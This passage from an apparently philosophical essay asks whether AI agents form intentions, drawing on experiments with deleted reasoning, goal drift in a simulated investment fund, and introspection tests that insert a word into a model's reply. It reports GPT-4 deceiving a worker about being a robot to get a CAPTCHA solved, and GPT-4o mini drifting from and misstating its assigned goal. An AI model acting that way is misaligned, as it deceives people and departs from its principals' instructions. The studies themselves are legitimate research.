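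Mouseli and Moayedi then chose 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases if it could read its old notes, but in only 10 if it couldn't. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. An agent that keeps a conclusion may therefore do worse than one that has lost it, if nothing makes the agent check whether the conclusion still holds.

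In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent partway through an office task and resumed it from the same point with different amounts of its reasoning. It scored 0.87 with all its reasoning, 0.87 with only the latest part, 0.76 with everything except the latest part, and 0.67 with none. In another comparison it scored 0.81 with none, which shows how imprecise these small tests are. In a separate test, they deleted the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to a file. Its score did not change, but it wrote more than twice as much new reasoning afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier reasoning matters most while it contains a useful result that isn't recorded anywhere else.

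In these experiments, the deleted reasoning could contain the plan itself or intermediate results, as well as the reasons for the plan. There seems to be no published study that removes the reasoning while holding the plan fixed. Such a study could give two groups of agents the same to-do list, explain the reasons for each step to only one group, and then change a fact that either removes the reason for a step or doesn't affect it. If agents without reasons are like the forgetful owner, they should too often carry out steps whose reason is gone or drop steps whose reason still holds.

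### Drifting from a goal that is still in view

An agent can also drift from its goal when nobody has deleted anything from its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. Their instructions told the agent, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The instructions stayed in the agent's context window throughout.

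The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments in the test with those it made under no pressure. If it put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares under no pressure and 60 per cent in the test, it scored 0.2 for drift. They tested four models and ran each condition 20 times.

All four models drifted to some extent, and drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. When simulated colleagues and investors also argued for profit, GPT-4o mini was asked its goal at the end and usually stated one that no longer matched its instructions.

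The agents that drifted kept seeking profit after it had stopped serving its original purpose, although that purpose was still stated in their context. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with filler text of the same length. The agents then drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When Arike and colleagues instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with strings of nonsense, the agents drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. The models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones.

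Restoring a lost rationale would not have helped the GPT-4o mini agents, because they could read when to stop pursuing profit and often didn't stop. The agent in the database example, by contrast, went wrong because it couldn't read the condition.

### A word inserted into a model's reply

The plans discussed so far were written down. An intention might also lie in a model's temporary internal states, the patterns of activity it computes as it reads and writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic published in 2025, examines experimentally whether models can report on their own internal states. This is hard to establish through conversation alone because a model may make up its answer.

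*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's reply. In its next reply, the model said the word was an accident. When the researchers also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal states from before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

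In both tests, the model saw the same inserted word in the conversation and had to explain it, so the difference came from its earlier internal states. Those states evidently carry information about what the model was about to write, which it can use later. This is some evidence for a record of intention that doesn't depend on written reasoning.

The experiment is weak evidence for a stored intention of the kind the owner has. The researchers asked the model about a word already in its reply, so they didn't test whether the model was settled on any future act or would resist reconsidering one. The model also accepted an intention that they had planted, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. When a program replaces a conversation with a summary, the model ordinarily computes new internal states from the summary, so anything the old states held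 about a plan is lost unless the summary contains it.

Other studies suggest caution about what models can report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect tampering with their internal states but couldn't reliably identify the added idea. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found no false alarms in similar tests, though the models missed some insertions. Both studies tested whether models notice an added idea, rather than whether they accept a word as their own, so neither overturns the "bread" result.

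### Whether any of this is an intention

Training also leaves dispositions in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text and normally stay fixed while it works. The agent's plan to delete the old table was in its text and would be lost if a summary omitted it. A tendency to check totals before deleting anything could be in its weights, where it would survive any summary and affect every task of that kind. In 2024, researchers found that a behaviour a model had learned could persist after they removed the written reasoning that had accompanied it in training.

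The case for calling the written plan an intention rests on what the plan does. The database agent's plan gave the agent a problem to solve, as Bratman says intentions do. The agent also checked whether its steps had worked, which is one of the roles of intention that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes from Bratman. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then deceived the worker. People had set the overall goal, but the model had formed this step itself, and the paper finds something analogous to an intention in a limited sense.

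On the other side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the forms of agency that people ascribe to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this doesn't show that the model has mental states. Grünbaum's point about Leonard Shelby's notes suggests another objection. Codex tells the model that a summary was written by "another language model", so the agent receives its own plan as if it were someone else's. It may adopt the plan, but on Grünbaum's view this would be a new decision based on a report.

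One reply compares the agent's summary to Otto's notebook. An agent that reads its summary doesn't usually deliberate about whether to follow it. Training has given it a general disposition to continue from such notes, and the notes specify the particular step, much as Otto's general commitment combines with his notebook entries. On this view, the text and the disposition together function as an intention, so the intention can survive in a summary that omits its rationale.

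This reply is convincing if an intention is whatever plays the roles Bratman describes and the agent also resists reconsidering without good cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came much closer to meeting that second condition in the investment test than GPT-4o mini did. The reply fails if an intention also requires a subject who wants or believes something in a fuller sense, and the experiments on deletion, summaries and drift don't address that.

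The disposition by itself is a weaker candidate for an intention. Bratman allows for general intentions, such as a policy of wearing a seat belt, but a person can reconsider a policy and give it up. A model that reconsiders can write down reasons not to follow the disposition this time, but this doesn't change the weights that produce it. In that respect the disposition is closer to the link between a word and a key press that made people press Q after they knew the task was over.
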